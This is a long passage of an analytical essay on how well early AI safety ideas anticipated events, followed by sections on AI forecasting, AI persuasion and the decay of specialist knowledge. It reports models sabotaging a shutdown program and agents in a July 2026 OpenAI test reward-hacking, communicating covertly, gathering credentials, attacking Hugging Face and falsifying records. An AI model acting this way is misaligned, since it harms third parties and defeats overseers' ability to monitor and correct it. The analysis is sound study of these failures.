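- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits from the office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

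The earlier researchers assumed that a system would learn either from labelled examples or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries to maximise a reward. They expected similar problems with other methods. The assumption is about half right for language models. Most of a model's knowledge comes from predicting text, but companies then use reinforcement learning to improve the model, for example by rewarding it when its code passes checks.

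Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. A complicated system has more flaws to exploit, and a good measure of success may stop being reliable when an agent tries hard to maximise it. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. None of this depends on the agent being a robot, so the idea also applies to language models.

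The remedies they suggested apply less well to language models. One was to penalise a robot according to how far it had moved the world from its starting state. They saw that such a robot would also resist changes made by anyone else, and that the result would depend on how the designers measured distance. That distance is hard to measure in an office and far harder to measure for an agent that works on the internet. Another suggestion was to stop an agent from finding out how its reward was calculated, but a language model may be able to read a published paper that explains it.

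But one of their warnings closely fits the 2025 experiment. They proposed trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, so that people would notice if it tried. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire, avoid it and do harm somewhere less obvious.

### A theory to build on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, aimed to work out how an ideal reasoner should behave before anyone built a powerful one. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out this agent-foundations programme in 2014. Its questions included how such a reasoner should assign a probability to a mathematical claim it hasn't yet proved, how it should reason about a world that contains it, and whether designers can make an agent corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist when people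 correct it or switch it off.

A simple example shows why the last question is hard. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off first. It has a reason to keep people away from the off switch. If its designers give it 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten people into pressing it. If they give it exactly 10, it gains nothing by disabling the switch, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none fully satisfactory.

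MIRI treated a powerful AI as close to a perfectly consistent maximiser, and hoped that its designers would understand it well enough to apply a theory to it. This assumption held up least well of the three. Nobody writes down what a language model should value as a list of points, and researchers can learn very little about what it wants, if it wants anything, from the billions of numbers inside it.

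MIRI could fairly reply that it was advising people on how to build AI, and that companies ignored the advice. Its theorems are also still true. But a specialist who had spent those years studying how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements would have found little direct use for her results in making a language model safer.

People can now test corrigibility, however. In 2025 Palisade Research, another non-profit, reported that some language models sabotaged a program that was about to switch them off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the models complied when told clearly that allowing the shutdown came first. That suggests the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, a different cause from the one in MIRI's arithmetic.

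### What happened in July 2026

A much larger incident tests several of these ideas at once. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of copies, or agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

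OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists reward hacking first among the four patterns of behaviour it blames for the incident. OpenAI illustrates it with a decade-old example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept collecting the same targets. The July test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that couldn't succeed as intended looked for another way to get a passing score.

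But they gained nothing by it. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and they soon worked out how to produce it without doing the task. They had also read about the test online and believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the data, so they kept working for days to fool a check that OpenAI's version didn't include. Unlike the robot in the 2016 paper, which exploits the reward it actually receives, these agents acted on a mistaken belief about a grader. OpenAI thinks they may have picked up the tendency to cheat earlier, because training had reinforced similar cheating and it had become more frequent.

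The second pattern was persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Amodei and colleagues partly anticipated this when they wrote that an agent that had found an easy source of reward wouldn't be inclined to stop. The other two patterns, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals, have no clear counterpart in their list of problems, which was built around a single robot. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest.

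Bostrom's idea that different goals lead to similar intermediate aims applies fairly well to these agents. OpenAI found that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be generally useful. They were less like the machine Bostrom imagined because their behavior depended more on their setting. In a test devised after the incident, the model's tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The simpler explanation for this difference is that these models don't have one fixed goal, though a model with one could also behave differently in different settings for strategic reasons. A few agents read the others' messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

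The models also write out much of their reasoning in more or less readable English, a helpful feature that none of the three early programmes had relied on. OpenAI has software that monitors this reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring.

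The investigators faced the problem of scalable oversight themselves. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't check most of its work.

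### Knowing what people want

The longest-running dispute about MIRI's early ideas concerns human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. When a man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, the building explodes and throws her body into the street. If he rules out explosions, the device can produce another outcome he forgot to exclude. Yudkowsky argued that a wish is safe only if it accounts for everything the person cares about.

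GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could easily have explained what was wrong with that rescue. Later that year, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people at MIRI should therefore consider this part of the problem easier than they once did.

Barnett claims that MIRI thought it would be hard to produce a function that rates outcomes roughly as ordinary people would. Readers often take him to mean that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, but he explicitly denies meaning this. He distinguishes producing such a function from understanding human values because a system that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. With a function, people can get a rating for any outcome and could in principle use it to direct another system. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing one.

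Yudkowsky replied that the warning was about making an AI pursue human values, which is different from making it able to predict them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made much the same point in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a machine told to make people happy might implant electrodes in their brains even though it understood that its programmers hadn't meant it to. Both drew the distinction years before GPT-4, so it wasn't invented afterwards as an excuse.

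Barnett could accept all of this. He says he is uncertain how hard it is to make an AI act on good values. But he argues that MIRI also treated the rating function as a serious obstacle, and he cites a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares both used the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. Barnett asks why they would tell that story if saying what Mickey wanted had never been the difficulty.

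The participants disagreed partly about how good the function has to be. GPT-4 gives sensible answers about burning buildings and broken vases, but a powerful machine searching for the outcome with the highest rating would examine much stranger possibilities and might find one that the function rates highly by mistake, as in the example of the robot and the bleach. Some participants also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while some of his critics meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

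Suppose GPT-4 had failed by recommending the explosion. If MIRI's supporters would have taken this as evidence that human values are hard to specify, they have to take its success as at least some evidence that these values aren't. So Barnett seems right that one difficulty has shrunk, at least for everyday cases. How much that matters depends on how large the difficulty was to begin with. Soares estimated that choosing something worth aiming at was less than a fifth of the whole problem, but he did so in 2023, when he already knew what GPT-4 could do.

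Later evidence is more relevant to the reply than to Barnett's claim. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, describes AI systems that knew their cheating went against what users intended and cheated anyway. Several of the agents in the July incident noted that they were attacking an unrelated company, probably without permission, and carried on.

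Barnett's kind of evidence may also be harder to trust with newer models. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought that GPT-4 couldn't be faking good behaviour, largely because it wasn't clever enough to do so consistently. That reason is weaker for models that can detect when they are being tested.

### How much credit should a loose prediction get?

An outcome is evidence for an idea only if it would have been less likely had the idea been wrong. For example, the claim that AI systems will sometimes do things their designers didn't intend might have had a 99% chance of looking true in 2026 on one theory of AI and a 95% chance on a rival theory. Seeing it come true should then raise an evenly divided person's confidence in the first theory from 50% to only 51%. A prediction that agents will try to tamper with their graders might have had chances of 90% and 30%, in which case seeing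 it come true should raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters exactly what an author wrote.

Reward hacking is somewhere between the two. The claim that it would become more common deserves credit because it could have turned out to be false. But the term is broad. OpenAI says that agents trying to look up solutions were a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the attackers were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Both count as reward hacking, so the 2016 paper would look equally good whichever account was right.

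Starting from the old idea also makes it easy to find a match. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the problems from the 2016 paper, finds a real case that fits each, and asks what the original framework leaves out. This is a reasonable way to improve the framework, but it doesn't test how well the framework predicted events, because someone looking for a case of unwanted side effects will find one. A fairer test would start with serious incidents chosen by people who hadn't read the 2016 paper, and count how many its five problems covered.

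People have interpreted the July incident in several ways. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review of the company's technical report, criticizes OpenAI for regarding the problem as mostly prosaic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. A reader replied that perhaps the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Someone who already held any of these views could find support for it in the same 70,000 messages.

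On the discussion site LessWrong, a curator who recommended *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago. The curator admitted, though, to not having accurately predicted details such as how the agents would reason or how some would recruit others to take risks for the group. The same is probably true of the early ideas in general, which helped people anticipate the kind of trouble but not what it would look like.

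People can get even the dates of these ideas wrong. In a podcast about the incident, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, discussed two stories by Paul Christiano about how AI might go wrong and dated both to roughly 2019. The corrections in *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident* say that he published the second in April 2021, after GPT-3 had shown what large language models could do.

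### Why METR and Redwood?

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. This would be a good case for checking whether early work on AI safety had prepared anyone for a real emergency, but OpenAI could have chosen them for several other reasons.

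Their concepts clearly shaped the inquiry. METR had just published a description of how outsiders could investigate the behaviour of AI agents after an incident. Six of the seven questions that the investigators agreed with OpenAI closely resemble questions in that description, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. CrowdStrike, a security company, was already helping to establish what the agents had done inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. OpenAI brought in a separate team to study the models' behaviour, presumably because it thought this required different knowledge. But most of that knowledge was recent. METR had learned to catalogue reward hacking by working with language models in 2025, which nobody could have done in 2016.

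The team also needed technical skills that many engineers have without having read Bostrom. They had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them and reconstruct the times of actions that the transcripts didn't record.

Standing and contacts may have mattered at least as much. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete as the most watched measure of AI progress. It also reports that Wijk and Cotra had led a study of what AI systems could get away with inside four companies, including OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), that project showed how outsiders could regularly assess a company's risks. So when OpenAI needed outside investigators quickly, it already knew two of these three people and had worked with their organisation.

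A well-known name also makes an inquiry more credible, whatever it finds. Some LessWrong readers thought that OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

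Neither OpenAI's 29 July announcement (OpenAI, 2026) nor its later account explains why the company chose METR and Redwood. The three explanations are also hard to tell apart from the organisations' history, because METR grew out of a research centre founded by Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The early ideas may have been useful in themselves, or they may mainly have brought together people who later acquired the relevant skills and connections.

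The investigators' long study of AI risk also didn't enable them to predict what they would find. Cotra lists five things she was very wrong about at the start, including the number of agents, their motives, their willingness to help one another and their attempts to falsify their own records. The team at first took a word in the agents' messages to mean a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit that the word was an agent's name. The team still produced a detailed account in less than a month. Perhaps years of thinking about misaligned AI helped its members learn quickly, as trying to invent a method helped the statistics students. To find out, OpenAI would have had to give the same transcripts to a second team that was equally good with language models but new to AI safety.

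## Will AI systems supply the expertise instead?

In the July investigation, an AI model did most of the reading for people who had studied misaligned AI for years. If AI keeps improving, this division of labour could undercut the whole case for early study. A government that suddenly needed experts on digital minds after AGI could run thousands of AI experts. They would know the literature better than anyone who began reading it in 2026, and they could examine real digital minds instead of imagined ones.

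In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse present this objection as a dilemma. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and people won't get to decide questions such as who owns the asteroids. If it is aligned, people can ask it to answer those questions for them. On this argument, alignment is the only thing worth working on beforehand.

AI systems may supply some of the expertise. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand can help patients only in the years before that happens. After that, AI will discover far more drugs than she can. Much the same is true of work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both technologies will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion.

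The value of a head start depends on how fast others can catch up. An AI system that did a year of a specialist's work in a week would need ten weeks to match ten years of study. That delay would hardly matter for a decision that can take years, but a month-long crisis would be over before the system caught up.

### What can't wait for better AI

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. More capable systems might come too late to undo this, because that group would control them. AI that can distort public debate may also arrive before AI that can help people govern it.

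Other problems can best be influenced long before they arrive. Countries are already setting norms on autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed that up much. A power-sharing bargain has to be made before AGI exists, so people can't leave it to AGI.

Early work can also delay a decision until AI can help with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a while, so that people could first use superintelligence to think about how to govern such settlement. A space lawyer working on this would need to know how to write a temporary ban that governments would sign and whose compliance they could check, but not how to divide up the galaxy. Writing such a ban is much closer to what space lawyers know today.

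Finally, decision-makers may be unable or unwilling to use AI advice. Procurement rules and worries about data privacy could keep it out of government at important moments. Some officials may distrust it, or follow it only when they like the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty, ideology or personal ties.

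This last exception is a weaker argument for studying a subject than it looks. A minister who rejects an AI's advice on digital minds because she dislikes the advice may also reject it from a human specialist. If she listens to the specialist because they have known each other for years, their relationship made the difference, and the specialist could have got the information from the AI.

Specialists could also help by making AI useful sooner. They could gather data about their subject, define its questions precisely and help officials get access to secure systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gaining even a few months could be enormously valuable. A specialist in digital minds who had asked the right questions could therefore be useful even if all her own answers were wrong.

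### Judgement for a few dollars

AI systems have improved quickly at the kind of forecasting that made superforecasters famous, so investing in judgement may be no safer than investing in subject knowledge. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test. That comparison used questions whose answers were already available, so the system could have found information about the outcomes during its research.

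In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar claim about its own leaderboard in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The null hypothesis was that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. P-values this high mean that the tests didn't detect a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

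ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated records, such as economic statistics and share prices. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from forecasting and betting sites, and the institute thinks they are a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first model to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

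Dominus compared each side's average squared error on market questions with the market's own. Cassi AI's error was 0.022 lower than the market's (95% interval about 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (about 0.002 to 0.035). The intervals overlap almost completely. The superforecasters' figure comes from 39 people who forecast once, in July 2024, on 57 market questions that now have answers.

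The forecasters could also see a recent market price, which helped the AI systems a lot. On the benchmark's index, someone who always says 50% scores 50. Dominus found that the institute's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems do much more research than these simple ones, but none of the 527 entries clearly beat the market once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Most post-AGI problems have no well-informed market to consult.

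Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts, objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. It also says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. It prefers a Financial Times test of forecasts about American interest rates, in which an AI system did only about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. In September 2025 the superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while the AI system's forecast fell below 90% before rising again.

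The humans and the newer AI systems also answered entirely different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest with the same questions, rules and information for both. The forecasting site Metaculus has run a similar contest, though its professional forecasters aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against the professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

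| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The professionals' lead that season was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

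In September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to humans and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters had given this a 15% chance two months earlier. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. It adds that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

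Superforecasters had expected to keep their lead for longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028. Many respondents thought an early AI win would mean little, because so many of the questions were about data. They may be right, but someone who trained in short-range forecasting because it seemed safer than space law now has a skill that many people can buy cheaply.

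### Questions with no quick answer

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the market had nearly settled them already. Performance on such questions is weak evidence of how well a system would judge the first decade after AGI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives one reason why skill on short-term questions might not carry over to long-term ones. Expecting slow change, the habit that probably misled superforecasters about AI, may work well over three months but badly over 30 years. An AI system tuned on short-term questions could pick up the same habit.

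Governments choosing a policy need conditional forecasts, such as how likely AI systems would be to seize power if they had property rights. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. If governments granted property rights only after AI systems had proved trustworthy, for example, a low risk of a takeover might reflect that trustworthiness rather than the effect of the rights. The institute is studying causal forecasts with a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

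AI progress has continued to surprise forecasters. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their underestimates. Anyone forecasting a post-AGI problem has to make assumptions about AI progress, and errors in those assumptions would affect almost everything else in the forecast.

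Agreement between forecasters doesn't show that their forecasts are good. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. All three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody will know for years whether the estimates were good.

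The same systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement had just put much of its money and effort into that goal. He decided that the question was too unusual for the systems and kept hoping, but admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. Many ministers would probably also reject forecasts that conflicted with theirs.

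None of this shows that people are better at such questions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with another such company, argues that AI's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases and detailed analysis. That advantage should shrink where there are few relevant past cases, but human specialists also have little evidence there.

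### Do specialists get more from AI?

If people will still make the decisions, it matters whether experts make better use of AI advice than novices do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced tutors and people who had never tutored judged whether a tutor had praised a student correctly. Both groups could use an AI's assessment. Those without experience tended to follow it, which made them more accurate. Experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right, so they gained less. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone.

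A specialist can easily make an AI's answers less accurate by overruling them. If an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and she overrules all ten wrong answers but also 15 right ones, accuracy falls to 85%. She improves on the AI only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

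If an AI was right only 60% of the time, a specialist who was more than one and a half times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one would be correct in most of their rejections. Specialists are therefore most useful as checkers where AI is least reliable, or where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. Both could be true of early decisions about digital minds. But a specialist who had never had feedback might not be able to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

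Other research suggests that specialists do notice more of AI's mistakes. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) studied people taking a test with an AI assistant and found that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore statements the assistant had made up. Experts mainly used the assistant to check answers they already had, while novices used it to learn. Novices' questions looked more expert because they often repeated the exam's wording, including its jargon. An AI system that judged an official's knowledge by his writing could likewise overestimate it and leave out explanations he needed.

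*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated to it, copied its output and checked only superficially. But people tended to get less of the task done when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. An official with a few days to decide would feel strong pressure to work like the novices.

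Whether novices gain more than experts also depends on the task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less experienced programmers benefit disproportionately from AI. But in an experiment it describes, ChatGPT made people significantly worse at a mathematics task, especially weaker participants, who struggled to spot misleading answers. Another study it reviews found that, among people of equal ability, those who best understood when they were likely to be right gained the most from AI.

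These experiments used tasks with known answers, or at least work that someone could assess, and compared people with different levels of experience in an existing skill. A specialist in the rights of digital minds may know the arguments thoroughly and still be a novice at judging which is correct. The results support training people to question AI output, but they don't show that ten years of study would make someone a good judge of AI advice on an unprecedented problem.

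### An adviser that can also persuade

A very persuasive adviser may pose a further problem for uninformed decision-makers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median treatment conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of humans moved people's opinions compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them. It includes canvassers from a later experiment.

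| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Most of them later returned for about eight more hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

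The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 at human speed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. An official who feels well informed after talking to an AI may therefore have absorbed many false claims.

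Knowing more about the issue made little difference to AI's lead over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't show how well knowledge protected anyone from being persuaded. The participants were also members of the public, not specialists who had spent years on the subject and could look up a suspicious claim.

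The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7, but neither effect was detectable on a new donation decision months later. Fading would help little if a minister signed an irreversible agreement the next morning, and the effect might not fade if a minister consulted the same system every day.

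Unlike these participants, ministers have staff, opponents and other advisers, any of whom could use AI to find flaws in an argument. A government could also require short written advice and allow time to check it. The experiment suggests that doing so would remove AI's advantage over a skilled human advocate, though such an advocate can also mislead people. A specialist would help mainly by knowing which claims to check first.

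### Questions, checks and signatures

Good Judgment argues that choosing the question is often half the work, and that no leaderboard measures it. People may not keep this job for long. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can already formulate their own questions. But a list of questions doesn't settle which of them matter. In a dispute over a deleted AI system, a lawyer could get an excellent answer about contracts and never think to ask whether the deletion had killed somebody.

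It's also hard to trust an AI's answers to questions in which it or its owner has a stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face pressure to train AI systems to deny that they are sentient, or to say that they prefer to serve, whether or not that is true. They also expect demand for systems that act as if they have feelings. If a government asked an AI system whether digital minds should have rights, the answer might mostly reflect how a company had trained it. A specialist who had already thought about this problem would know to compare systems from different developers and ask how each had been trained, even if she couldn't say which was right.

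Human experts may lose credibility before they stop being useful. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched an expert scan a patient for a blood clot, in some versions with an AI assistant that could correct her. Participants trusted the expert less when she made a mistake, but their trust in the assistant depended much less on how the scan went. If the public repeatedly saw AI correct specialists on space law or digital minds, those specialists might struggle to persuade people even when the AI was wrong.

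AI will probably make knowledge of published literature easy to get first. FutureSearch's system produced the forecast about respiratory infections in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. Short-range forecasting will probably soon follow. It should be harder for AI to supply knowledge of what a foreign minister would accept but has never said in public, unless she shares it with an AI system.

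Contacts and formal authority are different, because their value doesn't depend on people being better than AI. A treaty needs a signature from someone authorised by their country, however good an AI's draft is. Contacts and authority keep this value only as long as countries keep giving the authority to people. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing the future over to AI but expects strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists. If governments gave in to that pressure, a specialist's contacts in the foreign ministry could quickly become useless, because the people she knew would no longer make the decisions.

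## When does specialised study beat general preparation?

If people keep the authority to decide, a specialist's head start helps only if she can bring her knowledge up to date before the decision. A simple model shows what that takes. Let T be the time needed to learn a subject from nothing, s the survival share and W the decision window. The specialist has to replace the fraction 1 − s that no longer holds, so her earlier study is enough only if:

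(1 − s) × T ≤ W

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose T is 12 months. Then s must be at least 0.83 if the window is two months, but only 0.5 if it is six. A specialist who has kept half her knowledge needs six months to catch up, so with a two-month window she will be ready four months too late. She may still give better advice than a beginner in the meantime, which the condition does not account for.

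If the window (W) is 12 months or longer, an able newcomer has time to learn the whole subject. Early study therefore determines whether a fully informed adviser is available only when W is less than T, the time needed to learn the whole subject, but at least (1 − s) × T, where s is the share of early knowledge that survives. If half survives, the window must be at least six months but less than 12.

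If general learning ability, or an AI tutor, halves the time people need, the threshold for a two-month window falls from 0.83 to 0.67. A specialist with s = 0.7 who learns at the ordinary speed needs 3.6 months, and a newcomer who learns twice as fast needs six. A specialist with the same knowledge who also learns twice as fast needs 1.8 months, so only she would be ready in time. Subject knowledge and adaptability are complements when time is this short. With six months available, the fast newcomer would be ready too, and adaptability could replace early study.

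Twelve months may be enough to learn a literature but not to become someone a government should rely on. If becoming that person takes ten years, a specialist whose earlier study saves 90% of that time (s = 0.9) still has a year of work to do. To be ready within six months, the specialist would need s to be at least 0.95.

### How quickly does knowledge lose its value?

Economists call the loss of value in workers' knowledge and skills the depreciation of human capital. Walter and Lee distinguish technical obsolescence, which comes from ageing or disuse, from economic obsolescence, which comes from changes in the economy around the worker. The survival share is closer to the second. But someone who studies digital minds for two years and then takes another job will also lose some expertise through disuse.

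Greek teachers provide unusually good evidence on how skills decline with disuse. New graduates joined a waiting list for jobs in the order they received their degrees, so a small paperwork delay could make one teacher wait much longer than an equally good one. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2020) found that each extra year without formal work lowered the scores of a teacher's students by 0.05 standard deviations. Part of that drop came from the experience the teacher had missed. They estimate that skill itself declined by 4.3% a year among inexperienced teachers, and by 17.2% in noisier data mostly on more experienced teachers. The curriculum and technology stayed the same, so neither figure includes any loss from changed conditions.

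*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 to measure how the skills employers asked for had changed. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007, compared with fewer than 20% in law and education. About 16% of the computing advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Advertisements listed nine skills on average, so most of what these workers knew may still have been useful.

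Deming and Noray also built a model in which a fraction Δ of a job's tasks is new each year. Before counting what a worker learns on the job, her earnings are multiplied by 1 − Δ each year. If a specialist's knowledge shrinks in the same way, she can lose at most 1.8% of it a year and still have the 0.83 she needs after ten years, or 6.7% a year if she needs only 0.5.

In the published model closest to this subject, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assume that research loses about 3% of its value a year, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. They also guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Falling to 1% over those 28 years would mean a continuous loss of about 16% a year. The next table shows how long a specialist's knowledge would pass each test at these rates, with T at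 12 months and no further study.

| Loss per year | Survival share after ten years | Passes the two-month test for | Passes the six-month test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 18 years | 69 years |
| 3% | 0.74 | 6 years | 23 years |
| 16% | 0.20 | 14 months | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 0.14 | 11 months | 3.5 years |

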